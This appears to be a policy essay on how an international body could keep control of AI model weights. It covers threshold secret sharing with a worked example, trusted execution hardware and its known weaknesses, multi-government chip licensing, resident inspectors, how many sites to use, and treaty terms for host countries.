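To divide control of the weights among governments, the body only has to split an encryption key. It encrypts the two-terabyte file with a 32-byte key and can then store copies almost anywhere. It divides the key by threshold secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A chosen minimum number of members can rebuild the key together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

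Suppose that the key is the number 5 and that any three members should be able to recover it. The body picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and uses all three to define a curve:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

It calculates modulo 17, so it divides each result by 17 and keeps the remainder. The key is the value of the curve at x = 0. The first member receives the value at x = 1, which is 10. At x = 2 the sum is 19, so the second member receives 2. At x = 3 the sum is 32, so the third member receives 15.

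Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so three members can work back to its value at zero. For the points 1, 2 and 3, they multiply the first share by 3, subtract three times the second and add the third:

3·10 − 3·2 + 15 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17

Two members cannot do this. The first two know only that the key equals 24 plus the missing share, modulo 17. The key is 5 if the missing share is 15, 6 if it is 16, and 7 if it is 0. Each of the 17 possible keys matches exactly one possible share, and all are equally likely because the body chose the curve at random. More computing power would not help, because the two members lack the information. A real system uses a far larger prime than 17, but the arithmetic is the same.

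With Forethought's nine founders, six would have to cooperate to open the weights. The United States could not do it alone, or even with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But any four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing, and if four lost their shares, the key would be permanently lost.

Split keys would also help in a case like the Czechoslovak gold in 1939, because a coerced government could hand over only one share. The remaining members could then issue new shares to one another and destroy their old ones, which would make the captured share useless.

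The split key protects stored copies of the weights well, but it hardly protects a running model unless the hardware can keep the host out. A computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, which puts both the key and the weights in the memory of machines in the host's territory. Six governments might approve a training run in good faith while the host's engineers waited to copy the result. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they are far too slow for a model of this size.

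### What protected hardware can do

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents. Nvidia has built one into its AI chips since the H100. In principle, this could be combined with a split key. The manufacturer puts a separate secret key into each chip. When a server starts, the chip signs a report of the software it is running. The governments that hold shares of the split key check the report and send their shares, encrypted so that only that chip can read them. The chip then rebuilds the split key and decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

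Encryption helps against the easier kinds of theft. A technician who walks out with a drive has only an encrypted file. The company that runs the data centre should not be able to read its customer's model through its management software. If police unplug the servers and remove them, the key is erased from memory when the power is cut.

A host government is much harder to defend against because it can keep a working machine and examine it for as long as it likes. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the keys that Intel's protected environments use to prove they are genuine. The researchers could then make an unprotected Nvidia chip appear protected, so a key holder might have sent a share to the attacker. Intel and AMD do not promise that their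 products will stop attacks of this sort, which need physical access to the server, but physical access is the main concern for an AI body.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty mechanisms of this kind and concluded that protected environments on AI chips still need research and development before governments could rely on them. Ansari also reports, from a 2024 source, that Nvidia's version covered only one chip at a time. Nvidia has since introduced versions that cover several linked chips, but a large training run uses thousands. Even with better engineering, everyone would still have to trust the company that makes the chips and signs their software, and its home government might order it to sign a version with a back door.

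A stronger design would put the chip in a sealed case that wipes its secrets when someone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still rated the approach as needing research and development. Ansari argues that hardware need not be impossible to break into, so long as a break-in leaves evidence, as with the IAEA's seals. That standard is sensible for counting chips or checking how someone has used them, but it is too weak for protecting weights, because the host may have copied them before an inspector finds the broken seal.

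### Chips that need several governments' approval

Founders could also try to stop a host from using the chips it seized. Ansari describes a design that puts thousands of small circuits on each chip, each of which shuts down part of the chip unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. If several governments had to sign the licence, a host that seized the building could use the chips only until the current licence ran out. Belfield compares this kind of control to distributing a veto.

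No prototype of multi-party approval exists, and Ansari rates it as speculative. One estimate for a related feature, chips that measure their own use, is that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread adoption another four years. An AI body could skip most of the adoption period because only its own chips would need the feature. It would still have to persuade a manufacturer to make a special version for one customer.

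The design would also need a rule for when a government does not answer. If the chips stop, one member can halt the whole project by ignoring a message, much as a consulate can keep a delegate away by never deciding on a visa. If the chips keep running, a host can jam the connection and go on using them. A reasonable compromise would be to require six signatures out of nine and issue licences that last a few weeks, so that a brief network failure would not stop the chips. Forethought's kill switches need a similar rule, since a switch that any one leader could press would let any of the nine governments destroy the project. A milder version would let each government disable only the chips it had paid for.

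Approval systems do not stop the host from running copied weights on its own chips, and they give it no reason to keep the electricity on.

### Inspectors who live at the site

Resident foreign inspectors need no new technology, and Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that more physical access can often replace technical checks that do not exist yet. Inspectors could watch the server rooms, accompany repair staff and compare the network traffic with the body's own records. They would have a fair chance of noticing a device attached to a server's memory, which protected hardware might not detect.

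Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about ten people per site, allowing for holidays and illness, which costs little compared with 100,000 chips. The bigger drawback is that the inspectors are a security risk, because an engineer from a rival power who can look for a hidden device could also install one. Pairing inspectors from governments that distrust each other would help, as would a ban on removing storage devices, like the one in the MIRI draft.

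The host can also expel inspectors. North Korea expelled the IAEA's in December 2002 and went on to build nuclear weapons, but every other government could tell from the expulsion that something was wrong. An AI body could have its key holders stop approving work at a site as soon as inspectors were forced to leave. That would stop further training there, although the host could still keep whatever was already in memory if it could read it.

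### More sites and more places to steal from

The cheapest protection against losing the model is an encrypted copy in another country. Storing two terabytes of weights costs very little, and a thief couldn't use the copy without the key. The body would also need chips abroad to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could barely hold the weights, while five servers with eight chips each would leave enough memory to run the model. A body that lost all 100,000 of its chips could therefore still answer a few users from a small room abroad, though it could not train a successor. A thief who had the copy and the key could run the model with the same small amount of equipment.

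Replacing the lost capacity is far more expensive. To keep running at full strength after losing either of two sites, the body would need 100,000 chips at each, or 200,000 in total, twice as many as it uses. With three sites, each would need 50,000, or 150,000 in total, and with four the total falls to about 133,000. Each site also needs its own host agreement and power connection. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that planning a data centre can take months while permits for land and power take years, and it cites a reported wait of eight to ten years for a grid connection in Britain.

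More sites would make each host less important but give more people a chance to copy the model. Suppose that over some period each host has a 5 per cent chance of copying what is at its site and a 10 per cent chance of shutting the site down, and that the hosts act independently.

| Arrangement | Someone copies the whole model | The model cannot run anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | 10% |
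| Three sites, each with the whole model | 14% | 0.1% |
| Five sites, each with the whole model | 23% | 0.001% |
| Three sites, each with a third of the model | 0.01% | 27% |

The percentages are invented, and the hosts would probably not act independently. A supplier state could pressure all of them at once, and one spy with the right password might reach every site. But the direction of the trade-off does not depend on the exact figures. Going from one site to three removes nearly all the risk of a complete stoppage, while going from three to five mainly increases the risk of theft.

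The last row of the table describes a model whose layers are spread over three countries, so that no host has all of it. Data would have to pass through all three countries for each piece of text the model produced. A round trip between Geneva and Montreal through optical fibre takes at least 60 milliseconds, which would make the service slow but usable. But any one host could stop it, as with the accelerators at CERN. A host might also be able to train a replacement for the missing layers more cheaply than a whole new model.

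Training across borders is harder. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but the hypothetical model has 200 times as many. Large companies have gone further by linking their own data centres with fast private networks, as Google did for one of its Gemini models in 2023. On the hypothetical body's 10-gigabit connection, sending one full set of updates would take 27 minutes, so the sites could exchange them only occasionally. When sites train this way, each one usually holds a complete working copy of the model.

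A body of the hypothetical size might sensibly have one main site for training, a much smaller one abroad that can run the finished model, and encrypted copies of the model in several other countries. The main host would still have leverage over training. A much larger project might have to divide its computers between sites anyway to get enough electricity. Belfield expected that the biggest training runs of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of Switzerland's average electricity use.

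### Treaty terms

Whatever its founders build, an AI body will still depend on its host for electricity and entry, so it will need a legal process for when something goes wrong. Its treaty should let any member start an arbitration, which section 21 of the 1947 Agreement does not. It should also name the arbitrators in advance, so that the host cannot block the process as the United States did in 1988. The host could fairly worry that a hostile member would file complaints repeatedly, so a single arbitrator should be able to dismiss weak ones quickly. The MIRI draft has a useful timetable for the first steps, which gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern about its conduct and five days to explain itself.

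The arbitrators also need power to give binding orders before they decide the case, because a demolition like the one at UNRWA's compound can be over before an ordinary tribunal has formed. A determined host would ignore an interim order, so the arbitrators should address it to others as well. They could tell the key holders to stop approving work at the site and tell the second site to take over. They could also release money that the host had deposited abroad when it signed. A host might agree to the deposit to win the project, particularly if other countries were competing for it.

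An AI body should ask for stronger electricity guarantees than the UN has in New York, with a fixed supply and an annual limit on total hours of interruption. If interruptions exceeded the limit, the host would owe compensation whatever the cause, so nobody would have to prove that a series of short power cuts was deliberate.

A similar rule would deal with visa applications that never get a decision. If the host had not objected within, say, ten days, the applicant could enter on the body's own travel document. A host with evidence that someone was a spy could object and give its reasons to an arbitrator in private. The host would then have the security check that the 1947 Agreement lacks, but it would have to defend each refusal.

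Members also need a permanent right to speak and vote from abroad, not a resolution for a single session like the one the Palestinians received in 2025. Remote voting has a precedent in the Security Council, which voted by letter during the coronavirus pandemic. Remote votes should count towards the minimum number of members needed for a decision, or a host could still prevent decisions by keeping enough delegates out. The body would have to protect the connection against eavesdropping, and remote delegates would still do badly in some negotiations.

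The founders should agree on the terms for leaving before they build anything, to avoid the arguments over notice and price that the 1947 Agreement leaves open. An AI body's agreement could require two years' notice from either side and oblige the host to keep providing power and visas until the last day. It could also set a formula for the price of the building and grant export permission for the chips in advance. Key holders would approve moving the weights, and inspectors would then watch the staff erase the old machines.

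Intelsat's founders also set a date for renegotiating their terms. Forethought's draft does the same, but lets the interim terms last until five years after the project has built AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, the country hosting half the computers might have little reason to make concessions. Renegotiating before the first large training run would give the other members more bargaining power.
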